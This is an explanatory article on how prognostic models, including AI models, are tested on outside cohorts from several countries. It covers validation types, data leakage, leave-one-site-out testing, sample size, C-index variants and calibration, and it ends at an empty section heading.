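# Testing an AI prognostic model on outside cohorts from several countries

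## What is a prognostic model, and why test it on hospitals that had no part in building it?

A prognostic model is a rule that turns what doctors know about a patient today into an estimated risk of a future event, such as the return of a cancer or a death in intensive care. Some models are short equations that can be worked out on a calculator. Others are AI systems that learned from thousands of scanned microscope slides or hospital records, and their rules are too complex to write on a page. Doctors may choose a treatment based on the estimated risk, so it matters whether the estimate is right for the patients they see. The usual way to find out is external validation, in which researchers run the finished model, unchanged, on patients from a source its builders did not use and compare the predictions with what happened. When the patients come from several hospitals, often in several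 countries, researchers usually combine the results with a random-effects model, a way of averaging that lets the true performance differ from place to place.

### One patient and one predicted risk

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, print a small teaching model in full. It estimates the probability that breast cancer will return within five years of diagnosis, and it needs eight facts: the patient's age, whether she has passed the menopause, the size of the tumour, its grade (how abnormal the cells look), the number of lymph nodes with cancer in them, the level of oestrogen receptor in the tumour, and whether she has hormone therapy or chemotherapy. Each fact adds to or subtracts from a score according to a fixed weight. The score then goes into one line:

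risk = 1 − 0.507^exp(score)

The 0.507 is the probability that a patient with a score of zero goes five years without a recurrence. The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number, and a higher score means a higher risk.

For example, a postmenopausal woman of 55 might have a grade 3 tumour between 20 and 50 mm across, cancer in three nodes and a receptor level of 100 fmol/L. She is having hormone therapy but no chemotherapy. Her score is about 0.10, which makes the power 1.11. Since 0.507 to the power 1.11 is 0.47, her predicted risk is 53%. With cancer in ten nodes instead of three, it would be 71%.

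The 53% means that of a hundred women with the same eight facts, about 53 should have a recurrence within five years. Whether or not this woman has one, her outcome can't show that 53% was the wrong figure. Checking it requires following many patients for years.

### How a model learns, and how it learns too much

Researchers get those patients from a cohort, a group from one source whom they follow over time. Follow-up, the period in which they track each patient, often ends early. For example, a woman might move away after three years with no sign of cancer, so researchers know only that she was well until then. Statisticians call this censoring. Dropping her would waste three years of information, and counting her as cured would be a guess, so methods for survival data use the three years and treat what happened afterwards as unknown.

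Training sets a model's weights so that its predictions fit the outcomes in a cohort. In the breast cancer example, the weights come from 1,546 patients in Rotterdam. The danger is overfitting, in which the model learns chance patterns in its own cohort that will not recur in other patients.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrate the effect with data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They trained models to predict death within 28 days from four real variables, such as age and blood pressure, and ten variables of pure noise. They measured discrimination, which is how well a model assigns higher risk to patients who have the event than to those who don't; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on all the patients scored 0.815. The team then retrained the model on smaller samples, some with as few as 200 patients,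 and tested it each time on the same patients it had learned from. In the small samples the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, so some models looked nearly perfect because of the sample they were trained and tested on.

A model can also rank patients well but predict their risks inaccurately. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Riley and colleagues ran the Rotterdam model, unchanged, on 686 patients from a German breast cancer trial. Its C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks correctly, was 0.67, which is respectable in a field where prediction is hard. Calibration was worse. Cancer came back within five years in 51% of the German patients, 1.27 times the rate the model predicted, which puts the average prediction near 40%. The model underestimated risk across nearly the whole range, so its 53% prediction for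 the woman above would probably have been too low if she had been treated in that trial.

Which of the two failings matters more depends on the decision. A doctor with one free appointment and two patients only needs to know which patient is at higher risk, but a doctor deciding whether a risk is high enough to justify treatment needs an accurate estimate of the risk itself. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinic that offers a biopsy to any man whose risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If its model overestimates risk, many men will have unnecessary biopsies.

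### Same hospital, later date, other hospital, other country

The easiest way to test a prognostic model is internal validation, which uses patients from the hospital where the model was built. The builders hold back some of the patients, train on the rest and check the predictions on the held-back group, or they repeat this with a different group held back each time. A good result shows that the model learned more than chance patterns in its training sample. It can't show much about how the model would perform elsewhere, because the held-back patients were treated by the same doctors, with the same equipment and habits, as the training patients. Collins and colleagues object to papers that split one dataset at random and call the two parts independent. They advise against random splits in general, because a small dataset leaves too few patients in both parts and a large one has little overfitting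 to detect.

Temporal validation uses later patients from the same hospital, and it can show whether a model is going out of date. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for kidney injury in hospital that were trained on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and then followed up to 2012. Discrimination stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk. Still, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, classes temporal validation as a weak test because so much about the hospital stays the same.

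Geographical validation tests a model at a hospital that contributed no training data. In cancer care, that hospital may differ in imaging protocols, laboratory routines, treatment standards and patients all at once, which is why *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 guide to prediction models in oncology, rates this as the more stringent test. A hospital in another country also works within a different health system. According to Van Calster and colleagues, a model from a specialist hospital may give invalid risks at a regional hospital or at a specialist hospital abroad. The Rotterdam model was tested abroad, in Germany, but a single test like this cannot show whether the country, the trial's entry rules or something about those particular clinics pushed the recurrence rate above the predictions.

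These practical categories rest on an older distinction that Justice and colleagues drew in 1999 between reproducibility and transportability. *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* summarizes reproducibility as the ability to predict accurately for new patients from the same population, and transportability as the ability to do so for patients from "a different but plausibly related population". Internal validation can test only reproducibility. Validation at an outside hospital may test either, depending on how much its patients and care resemble those in the training data, so validation at a nearby hospital can be a weaker challenge than the word "external" suggests.

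Altman and Royston (2000), in *What do we mean by validating a prognostic model*, took validation to mean establishing that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data were used to build it. They distinguished statistical validity from clinical validity, and a model can have one without the other. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It overestimated risk for patients it placed above 20%, but it was very well calibrated between 5% and 10%, the range where they expected predicted risk to affect treatment decisions, so a doctor might still use it safely.

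The distinction between reproducibility and transportability is visible in cardiology data. In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) had clinicians grade how closely the patients in each outside test resembled those in the training data, using factors such as the setting, entry criteria and treatments of the time. They then measured how much of each model's above-chance discrimination was lost in the outside test. A fall from 0.80 to 0.77 is a loss of 10%, because chance is 0.5. The median loss was 3.7% when the two groups were closely related, 9.0% when they were related and 17.2% when they were distantly related.

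### How seldom anyone runs the outside test

Wessler and colleagues searched for outside tests of 1,382 cardiovascular models from papers published between 1990 and 2015, and found none for 807 of them (58%). For 86% of the models, there was no outside information on calibration. In about four of five outside tests, the model discriminated less well than its builders had reported. The median AUC (the C-index for yes/no outcomes) was 0.73 in the outside tests, against 0.77 in the original papers.

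Outside tests are also uncommon for newer AI models, although they are becoming more common. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found them in 84 of 572 studies (14.7%) of models that warn of deterioration in intensive care. The yearly share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% in 2022. But the outside data often came from the same two public American datasets, at least one of which appeared in 83% of the studies with an outside test. In kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, found that 21 of 169 AI studies used outside data.

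Counts across medical AI as a whole are lower still. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found external validation in 3.7% of the machine-learning articles. Of the 239 examples, 232 came from the last five years of that period. The search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, so it will have missed tests mentioned only in the body of a paper, and some of the machine-learning articles surely had no model to test. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review of September 2026, reports a similar figure, 5.5%, for external and multicentre validation combined.

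*Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data* (Jennings, Broad and colleagues, 2025) reviews 48 studies of AI models that predict cancer survival by combining microscope images with molecular data such as gene activity. Only five studies tested the combined model on outside patients, with C-indices from 0.583 to 0.778. Four more had outside patients but tested only a version of the model that used a single type of data. Only four of the 48 checked calibration. All 48 relied on one public American collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and Jennings and colleagues worry that the field may be overfitting to it.

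By contrast, *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (July 2026) found outside tests for 35 models, or 46% of those it reviewed. But the testing was uneven, with 16 outside studies across ten countries for the Palliative Prognostic Index and six for the next most tested model.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because some reviewers counted models and others counted articles, but together they show that outside testing is the exception in most fields. Models are plainly reaching patients without it. *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) followed a random sample of 109 papers that had introduced regression models in any field of medicine. For 18 of them (17%), a model was later tested on outside patients. The team also asked the papers' authors whether clinics were using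 the models. They received answers for 34 papers, and 17 of those reported that a model was in use. Only four of the 17 had a later outside test. Two thirds of the authors did not reply, so the true rate of use is unknown.

### Why one outside test settles little

As a remedy, Marconi and Cabitza want journals to make an outside test a benchmark for publishing a new model. Collins and colleagues think this is misguided. They argue that builders who own data from several hospitals should train on all of it, and estimate the variation between hospitals by leaving out each in turn. Van Calster and colleagues add that a compulsory test invites researchers to report only the setting where the model did well. The cardiology data give that suspicion some support. On the scale of lost discrimination described above, outside tests published in the same article as the new model came out 9.8 percentage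 points better than later tests by unconnected researchers. I think the critics have the stronger argument about single tests, but it doesn't count against later independent testing, which they want more of.

A single test of a prognostic model can be misleading, because the model's performance can vary widely from one test to another. Researchers have tested the logistic version of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, 94 times. Its AUC ranged from 0.48, which is no better than chance, to 0.90, which is excellent.

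Averaging many tests solves part of this problem. Van Calster and colleagues cite an evaluation of a model that predicts death in hospital from Covid-19. The evaluation used patient data from 24 cohorts in 16 countries. The average C-index was 0.77, but the likely range for a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65, meaning that the model predicted too many deaths on average, and the likely range for a new cohort was 0.23 to 1.89. The model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur at one hospital and about half as many at another. Anyone who evaluates a model across countries therefore needs to measure both its average performance and how much that performance varies between cohorts.

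## How is a multi-country evaluation set up so that the test is fair?

A fair test matches the situation when doctors first use a model in a new hospital. The model is finished, the patients' outcomes are still unknown, and nobody can adjust the model to suit patients who have not arrived yet. Researchers working with old records could look up every outcome, so they have to keep that knowledge from influencing the test, mostly by fixing their decisions before they run the model.

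### The order of work

A fair test starts with the choice of cohorts. Riley and colleagues say the patients should match those for whom doctors would use the model, with the same entry rules and the same kind of clinic, and that follow-up should cover the prediction period. Researchers often use whatever data are available instead. UK Biobank, a large research collection, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on it doesn't show how well a model would work for a 75-year-old woman.

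The inputs also have to be available when the prediction is made. Liu and Liang (2026), in *Deep learning-based cross-attention fusion of multimodal MRI for survival prediction*, built a model that predicts survival with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from MRI scans and a few clinical facts. One of those facts is whether the patient had further treatment after surgery, which doctors don't know at diagnosis. This variable also partly records the outcome, because a patient who dies within weeks of the operation may never start treatment. Liu and Liang acknowledge the timing problem, and when they ran a version without the variable, the C-index fell from 0.691 to 0.642.

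Next, the team freezes the model's weights, the scaling of its inputs, the rule for missing values and any cutoff that separates high risk from low. For an equation like the Rotterdam breast cancer model, the team also freezes the baseline figure (the 0.507 in the formula). If the builders never published that figure, outsiders can test how well the model ranks patients but can't calculate anyone's risk.

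Then the team agrees on one endpoint and one time horizon. *Multi-modal AI for comprehensive breast cancer prognostication* (Witowski, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a C-index of 0.71 for the recurrence test when the endpoint is return of the disease and 0.65 when it is death from any cause. A team that chose its endpoint after seeing both numbers could choose the one with the higher score. The team must also count time from the same event in every cohort. Of the two public collections that Liu and Liang used, one counts survival from the first operation and the other from the pathologist's diagnosis. They counted from the operation in both, since the diagnosis has the same date as the operation.

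The team runs the model only at this point, using code rather than working by hand, and does not refit it. Hospitals often lack one of the inputs, so the team has to decide how to fill the gap before it sees any results. Liu and Liang limited their model to three common types of MRI scan partly because one collection lacked a fourth.

Finally, the team reports the results for each cohort, including those where the model did badly. Two large evaluations of QRISK2, a British model that estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, covered 176 and 364 general practices. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets*, point out that both gave results only for all the practices combined, which would have hidden any practice where the model failed.

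### How a held-out hospital leaks into training

Leakage happens when information from the test patients reaches the model while its builders are still working on it. It is often accidental and usually makes the model's performance look better than it is.

A test is most clearly unfair when it includes patients the model was trained on. Hospitals send cases to national registries and public research collections, so the same woman can be in a hospital's own files under one number and in a public collection under another. If the developers train on the collection and test on the hospital's patients, the model may already have learned her outcome. Anonymous records make these duplicates hard to find. Researchers can match patients on age, diagnosis date and tumour size, or leave out any hospital that supplied the collection.

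Tuning on test results is harder to notice than training on test patients, because no test patient's record enters the training data. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a model, all with a true C-index of 0.70 at the held-out hospital, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the shifts are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 0.745 on average, so a team that reports that score will overstate the model's performance by about 0.045. In practice, versions of one model make similar errors, so the gain is smaller, but it still won't carry over to the next hospital.

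Test data can leak into the choice of cutoff in the same way. If a team picks the cutoff that gives the widest gap between high-risk and low-risk patients in the test data, part of that gap will be due to chance. Splitting each test cohort at its own median also uses test data, and it labels half the patients high-risk even at a hospital where nearly everyone does well. A doctor seeing a single patient also has no cohort from which to calculate a median. Witowski and colleagues avoided the problem by setting their cutoff on training patients from New York University.

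A newer risk with image models is that the network may have processed the test slides during training. Many image models learn in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a large network learns general visual features from huge numbers of images, usually without patient outcomes. In the second, a smaller model learns to predict outcomes from those features. Public slide collections are convenient for both pretraining and testing. If one collection is used for both, no outcomes have leaked, but the network has already adapted to the test hospitals' stains and scanners, an advantage it would not have at a hospital whose slides it had never processed. Witowski and colleagues' image model learned from 45,000 slides, its builders tuned it on mostly public benchmarks, and one of the five test cohorts came from the public Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). To judge the result for that cohort, a reader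 needs to know which slides were used to train and tune the model.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Few teams have enough hospitals to set several aside. A common solution is leave-one-site-out testing, which medical statisticians also call internal-external cross-validation. With K hospitals, it works like this:

1. Set hospital 1 aside.
2. Train the model on the other K − 1 hospitals. Do all the tuning there too, and fix the cutoff there.
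3. Run the result, unchanged, on hospital 1, and record its discrimination and calibration.
4. Repeat until every hospital has been the one left out.
5. Report all K results, then train the final model on all K hospitals.

The loop produces K slightly different models, none of which doctors will use. It therefore estimates how well the method of building a model works at a hospital outside the training data. The final model is trained on more data, so it may do a little better. But it may do worse if the next hospital differs from these K hospitals more than they differ from each other.

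Ordinary cross-validation mixes patients from all the hospitals and divides them at random, which can let a model take a shortcut. Suppose cancer returns twice as often at hospital A as at hospital B, perhaps because A treats sicker patients. A model that recognises A's scanner can rank A's patients above B's for risk and score well without learning anything about tumours. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies*, a paper from October 2026, notes that a model cannot use such shortcuts when the held-out cohort is new to it and comes from a single source.

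*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) compares random four-fold cross-validation with leaving out one whole source at a time, using models that classify heart tracings. Random cross-validation gave higher scores for every type of model tested. The leave-one-source-out scores were usually closer to the models' performance on separate test data, with an average error near zero, but they varied more from one source to another because each score comes from a single hospital.

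Machine-learning researchers call the same loop multiple-source cross-validation, a term from a 2013 paper by Geras and Sutton. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (Afendras and Markatou, 2016) takes from that paper the term out-of-source error, which is the error a model makes on data from a source that was absent from training. Ordinary cross-validation can't estimate this error because it assumes that training and test data come from the same source.

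Later teams adapted the loop for building models. In the October 2026 breast biopsy study, two cohorts always stay in the training set, and three others take turns as the held-out cohort. Keeping a cohort in the training set makes sense when it is useful for training but would give an unreliable score on its own. The team uses the three held-out results to tune the model, select a version and calibrate it. This is a sensible way to pick settings that transfer between hospitals, but the winning score is no longer an unbiased estimate, for the same reason as in the 50-version example. To get an unbiased estimate, a team must either repeat the whole tuning process inside each round of the loop or test the model on hospitals that were kept out of that process.

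Witowski and colleagues developed their test on ten cohorts with a similar loop and used five more only for evaluation. Results on fully untouched cohorts like these estimate how the frozen model that a clinic would receive performs at those particular hospitals. The drawback is that their patients can't help to train it. The cohorts also stop being untouched if the builders revise the model after seeing its results there, because they have then started to tune on them.

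### An example from brain cancer

Liu and Liang used data from 386 patients in three cohorts: their own hospital in Fuzhou, the Chinese Glioma Genome Atlas (CGGA) and the American TCGA. They first ran five-fold cross-validation with the cohorts mixed, and then held out each cohort in turn.

| Cohort | Patients | Deaths | C-index, cohorts mixed | C-index, cohort left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzhou | 226 | 169 | 0.688 | 0.671 |
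| CGGA | 62 | 54 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| TCGA | 98 | 90 | 0.689 | 0.632 |

The model did worse on every cohort when that cohort was left out of training, and its performance dropped most on the American patients. Without them, it was trained only on Chinese cohorts. This fits the idea that models transfer less well between countries, but one American cohort of 98 patients is weak evidence for it. The 95% interval around the mixed score for TCGA was already wide, from 0.614 to 0.749.

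Predictions from the scans alone generalised poorly to new cohorts. Their C-indices were 0.62 to 0.65 when the cohorts were mixed and 0.56 to 0.59 when the test cohort was left out of training, so much of the combined model's performance came from the clinical data.

For the leave-one-out runs, Liu and Liang fixed the high-risk cutoff at the median score of the training cohorts and applied it unchanged to the held-out cohort. The high-risk and low-risk groups still had clearly different survival in all three held-out cohorts. In the mixed analysis, they used each cohort's own median.

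The held-out cohorts were not completely unseen, however. Before any survival training, the networks were trained to outline tumours on the scans of all 386 patients. This stage used no survival data, and Liu and Liang tested its effect by repeating the pretraining on the training patients only. The C-index for the scans alone was 0.629 both ways. But they ran this check in the mixed analysis, where the training patients include some from each cohort, so both versions were pretrained on scans from every source. The check therefore can't show how much the networks gained from pretraining on scans from a hospital that was meant to be new. Liu and Liang also compared six network designs on patients from all three cohorts and took the best-scoring one into the leave-one-out test. Both problems would tend to make the left-out scores slightly too high.

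### How many events a cohort needs

For survival and yes/no outcomes, the number of events usually matters more than the number of patients. Witowski and colleagues' smallest test cohort had 168 patients, and the 95% interval for its C-index was 0.49 to 0.75, which ranges from no better than chance to good. Liu and Liang's CGGA cohort had only 62 patients but a narrower interval, 0.64 to 0.78, because 54 of them died. Only 8% of the patients in the breast cancer test cohorts had a recurrence.

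For years, researchers relied on a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommended these numbers in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, after drawing samples of different sizes from a large dataset and testing six published models on them. In a review of 78 validation studies published in 2010, 46% had fewer than 100 events.

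Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace the rule with a sample size calculation. The researcher estimates how common the event will be, how well the model will discriminate and how widely its predictions will vary, then decides how narrow the confidence interval around each performance measure has to be. This gives a sample size for each measure, and the researcher uses the largest.

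Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with Covid-19 will deteriorate, which happened to 43% of them. Take the ratio of observed to expected events (the O/E ratio), and assume that its true value is 1. The standard error of its logarithm is

√((1 − p) / (N × p))

where p is the share of patients who have the event and N is the number of patients. With p = 0.43 and N = 423, this comes to 0.056. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 0.110 on the logarithmic scale, which puts the ratio between 0.90 and 1.12. The width is 0.22, the target that Riley and colleagues had set, so this measure needs 423 patients, of whom about 182 would have the event. (The line of software code printed with the example has a width of 0.12, apparently a slip. It would require about 1,400 patients.)

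The study needs 347 patients to estimate the C-index with a confidence interval 0.1 wide. To estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly, with an interval 0.3 wide, it needs 949 patients and 408 events. The larger requirement sets the sample size at 949 patients, about four times as many as the 100-event rule would give.

To see how much extra patients improve precision, the team simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model at several sizes. With 100 events, the observed risk at a given predicted risk varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between studies over most of the range. With 408 events, it varied by 5 to 15 points. The team thought going up to 918 events was hard to justify because it reduced the variation only to 5 to 10 points.

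The sample size needed depends on the patients as well as the model. If the patients are more alike than expected, their predictions fall in a narrower range, and estimating the calibration slope precisely takes a larger sample. When follow-up times vary and some patients are censored, no simple formula exists, so researchers simulate datasets with realistic follow-up and see how much the results vary. In a multi-country evaluation, the datasets often exist already, so researchers can instead calculate how precise the estimates from each cohort will be. Small cohorts can still contribute to an average, but a surprising result from one of them may be due to chance.

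### Ten hospitals in one country, or one in each of ten

More hospitals don't always make a test broader. Hospitals in the same country tend to share treatment guidelines, screening programmes and referral rules, all of which affect how often the event occurs. Suppose a country screens so thoroughly that doctors find most tumours early. A model trained elsewhere might then predict too many recurrences at all ten hospitals tested there, with O/E ratios of about 0.7 at each. Someone who looked only at the spread might conclude that the model transfers well, even though it overestimated the risk in the only new country tested. The results would give a good idea of how the model would perform at an eleventh hospital in that country, but they would be little guide to other countries. The QRISK2 evaluation has the same limit, although it covered 364 general practices.

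Testing a model at one hospital in each of ten countries gives a rough idea of how it might perform in an eleventh. But the variation in results combines differences between countries with the ordinary differences between any two hospitals. If the model does badly at the only Polish hospital, researchers can't tell whether the cause is something about Poland or something about that hospital. A single hospital also may not represent its country well, especially if it is a university centre that takes the hardest cases. To separate the two kinds of difference, researchers need several hospitals in each of several countries.

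A multi-country evaluation also needs test data from each country it counts. Witowski and colleagues' patients came from seven countries, but some of those countries supplied only training data.

### What the guidelines require

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they build or evaluate a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. It replaces a list from 2015. Under its definition, evaluation data must be distinct from the data used for training, tuning and choosing between models, with no patients in common, which helps prevent leakage. The evaluation data should also represent the people for whom doctors will use the model.

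*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) sets out a separate list of 19 items, TRIPOD-Cluster, for data grouped by hospital or country, for example. Researchers who follow it report each cohort's dates, treatments, size, number of events, follow-up and missing data, and note where the cohort's definitions differ from those in the training data. They give performance for each cohort and overall, with the uncertainty, and explain how they measured the variation between cohorts. An AI model tested in several countries falls under both lists. Both cover reporting, so a study with data leakage can still satisfy them if it describes the leakage in full.

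*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction model studies, designed for reviewers, journal editors and health authorities, among others. It has 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it evaluated one, in four areas: the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome, and the analysis, which includes sample size and leakage. According to *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a June 2026 review that used the tool, a single "no" or "probably no" puts the whole area at high risk of bias. A large study with one doubtful step can therefore get the same rating as a badly flawed one, and the rating doesn't measure how far off the results are.

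Researchers also don't always use these terms as Moons and colleagues define them. Under their definitions, leaving out one cohort at a time is internal validation if all the cohorts go into the final model. Liu and Liang call it external validation in their abstract but an approximation in their methods section. Readers who see "external" in an abstract still have to check whether any hospital's data were kept out until the model was finished.

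## What is measured in each cohort?

Once the frozen model has run on a cohort, researchers have a predicted risk and a follow-up time for each patient, and a record of whether the event happened in that time. They can calculate many performance measures from these data. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss 32 for yes/no outcomes alone in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The most useful measures show whether the model ranks patients correctly by risk, whether its predicted risks match how often the event happens, and whether doctors who acted on its predictions would do more good than harm.

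### Ranking patients when some outcomes are unknown

The C-index scores a model on pairs of patients. Two patients form a comparable pair if researchers know which of them had the event first, so the one with the shorter follow-up must have had the event. If her follow-up simply ended, her event might have come before or after the other patient's, and the pair drops out. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, write the version that Harrell and colleagues proposed in 1982 as

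C = Σ Δᵢ · I(Tᵢ < Tⱼ) · I(Mᵢ > Mⱼ) ÷ Σ Δᵢ · I(Tᵢ < Tⱼ)

Both sums cover every ordered pair of patients i and j. T is the follow-up time, M is the model's risk score, and Δ is 1 for a patient who had the event and 0 for a censored one. I(…) equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts comparable pairs, and the numerator counts those in which the model assigned the higher risk score to the patient whose event came first.

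Take five invented women with breast cancer:

| Patient | Follow-up ended | Reason | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | year 1 | recurrence | 60% |
| Bea | year 2 | recurrence | 30% |
| Cleo | year 3 | moved away, no recurrence | 40% |
| Dora | year 4 | recurrence | 45% |
| Eva | year 6 | recurrence | 20% |

Five patients make ten pairs. Ana relapsed first and had the highest predicted risk, so her four pairs are all correct. Bea relapsed next, but the model gave Cleo and Dora higher risks than hers, so only her pair with Eva is correct. Nobody knows whether Cleo relapsed before Dora or Eva, so those two pairs are excluded. Dora relapsed before Eva and had the higher risk, so that pair is correct. Six of the eight comparable pairs are correct, so the C-index is 0.75. With longer follow-up of Cleo, it would have been 0.80 if she relapsed between Dora and Eva, and 0.70 otherwise.

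Censoring removes more of the pairs whose first event comes late, because a pair with a first event at year 8 counts only if follow-up lasted that long. Most of the remaining pairs in a cohort with short follow-up therefore have an early event. These pairs tend to be easier to rank because a cohort starts with patients at every level of risk, but by year 8 many high-risk patients have already had the event and those who remain are more alike.

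Rahman, Ambler and colleagues (2017), in *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models*, used simulation to measure how censoring affects Harrell's C-index. They took patient records from the same German breast cancer trial on which Riley and colleagues tested the Rotterdam model, generated outcomes from a known model, and censored a varying share of patients at random. The C-index averaged 0.690 with no censoring, 0.701 with 50% and 0.711 with 80%, although neither the model nor the mix of patients had changed. The C-indices at two hospitals could therefore differ by 0.02 just because one followed its patients for longer. Heavy censoring is common in early breast cancer, including in the test cohorts of Witowski and colleagues, because few patients have a recurrence during follow-up.

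Uno and colleagues' 2011 version corrects for this by giving more weight to pairs that censoring makes scarce. Each pair gets a weight of 1/G², where G is the estimated probability that a patient is still in follow-up at the time of the pair's first event. G is squared because both patients had to stay in follow-up. In the example, three women were still in follow-up at year 3 and one of them left, so G is 2/3 from then on. The seven pairs in which Ana or Bea had the first event keep a weight of 1, and the pair of Dora and Eva gets 2.25. The correct pairs add up to 7.25 out of 9.25, so Uno's C-index is 0.78.

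In the simulation, Uno's version stayed at 0.690 up to 50% censoring and reached only 0.698 at 80%. But at 80% censoring it was less stable than Harrell's, with a standard deviation between simulated datasets of 0.056 against 0.037, because a few patients with long follow-up had very large weights. If only 5% of patients are still in follow-up, a pair gets a weight of 400. The usual remedy is to count only pairs whose first event came before a fixed time. When Rahman and colleagues set that limit at three years, Uno's version averaged 0.704 at every level of censoring and varied no more than Harrell's. Sierra and colleagues found that some software applies no limit unless the user asks for one.

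The standard weights also assume that a patient's prognosis is unrelated to when follow-up ends. This assumption fails if the sickest patients stop coming to the clinic. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) simulated cohorts in which early events were linked to early censoring. As the link grew stronger, the model's true C-index fell from 0.634 to 0.609, while the estimates from censored data became more biased and could even rise. No commonly used version of the C-index corrects for this.

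Doctors often want to know the risk by a fixed date, and Riley and colleagues consider a time-dependent AUC more informative for this. For a five-year AUC, researchers compare patients who had the event by year 5 with those who reached year 5 without it, weighting them to account for censoring, much as in Uno's version. In the example, Ana, Bea and Dora had relapsed by year 5 and Eva had not. All three had higher predicted risks than Eva, so the AUC is 1. The model's mistake over Bea and Dora doesn't affect the AUC, because both relapsed within five years. For the Rotterdam model in the German trial, the five-year AUC was 0.71, compared with a C-index of 0.67.

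The choice of C-index version can even reverse a comparison between models. Sierra and colleagues tested five survival models on 1,937 breast cancer patients. A neural network called DeepHit ranked first, at 0.660, on a version that compares two patients' predicted survival at the time of the earlier event, but last, at 0.591, on a version that first reduces each patient's predictions to one score. One Python package can also make a bad model look good, because it reports C or 1 − C, whichever is larger. A model that ranked patients mostly backwards, with a C-index of 0.35, would appear to score 0.65. A team that evaluates a model in ten countries can avoid these problems by running the same code on every cohort. Someone who collects C-indices from published papers can't do this, so some of the spread between them may come from the software.

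### Right order, wrong risks

The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a diagnostic model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the model would stop recommending advanced surgery, even to women who almost certainly had cancer.

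A less extreme case is a model that doubles everyone's risk. Suppose a cohort contains four groups of 100 patients, and two models make these predictions:

| Events observed | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 40% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 80% |

Both models rank the risk groups perfectly and have an AUC of 0.74. The AUC is below 1 because most patients stay well even in the highest-risk group. But model B's predicted risks are wrong by a factor of two for everyone.

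The O/E ratio, observed events divided by expected events, shows this. The expected number is the sum of the predicted risks. There are 75 observed events for both models. Model A's predicted risks add up to 75, so its ratio is 1, and model B's add up to 150, so its ratio is 0.5.

When data are censored, counting only recorded events gives too low a rate, because some patients have the event after their follow-up ends. In the German trial, 299 of 686 women (44%) had a recorded recurrence, but the estimated five-year rate, which allows for censoring, was 51%. Using the 44% figure would have given the Rotterdam model an O/E ratio of about 1.1 instead of 1.27, hiding most of its error.

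The O/E ratio is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The calibration slope detects one common pattern, in which predictions are too extreme at both ends. For survival data, researchers fit the equation

event rate = baseline rate × exp(slope × score)

to the new cohort, where the score is the model's own weighted sum, as in the Rotterdam equation. A slope of 1 means that the score separates patients by the right amount. With a slope of 0.5, a patient whose score implies four times another's event rate really has only twice that rate. The usual cause of a slope well below 1 is overfitting.

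A model can do well on one of the two measures and poorly on the other, so researchers need both. The heart attack model that Riley and colleagues tested had an O/E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72, because it overestimated the highest risks. The Rotterdam model had a good slope, 1.10, but a poor O/E ratio.

A calibration plot shows a model's calibration most fully. It has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis, so a well-calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Model B's curve would rise only half as steeply. Many researchers plot just ten points, one for each tenth of the patients. For the heart attack model, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20% and the last averaged about 40%, so the points did not cover the highest predictions, where the error was worst. Riley and colleagues therefore insist on a smooth curve fitted to all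 the patients' data, with a confidence interval.

### Hazard ratios and their units

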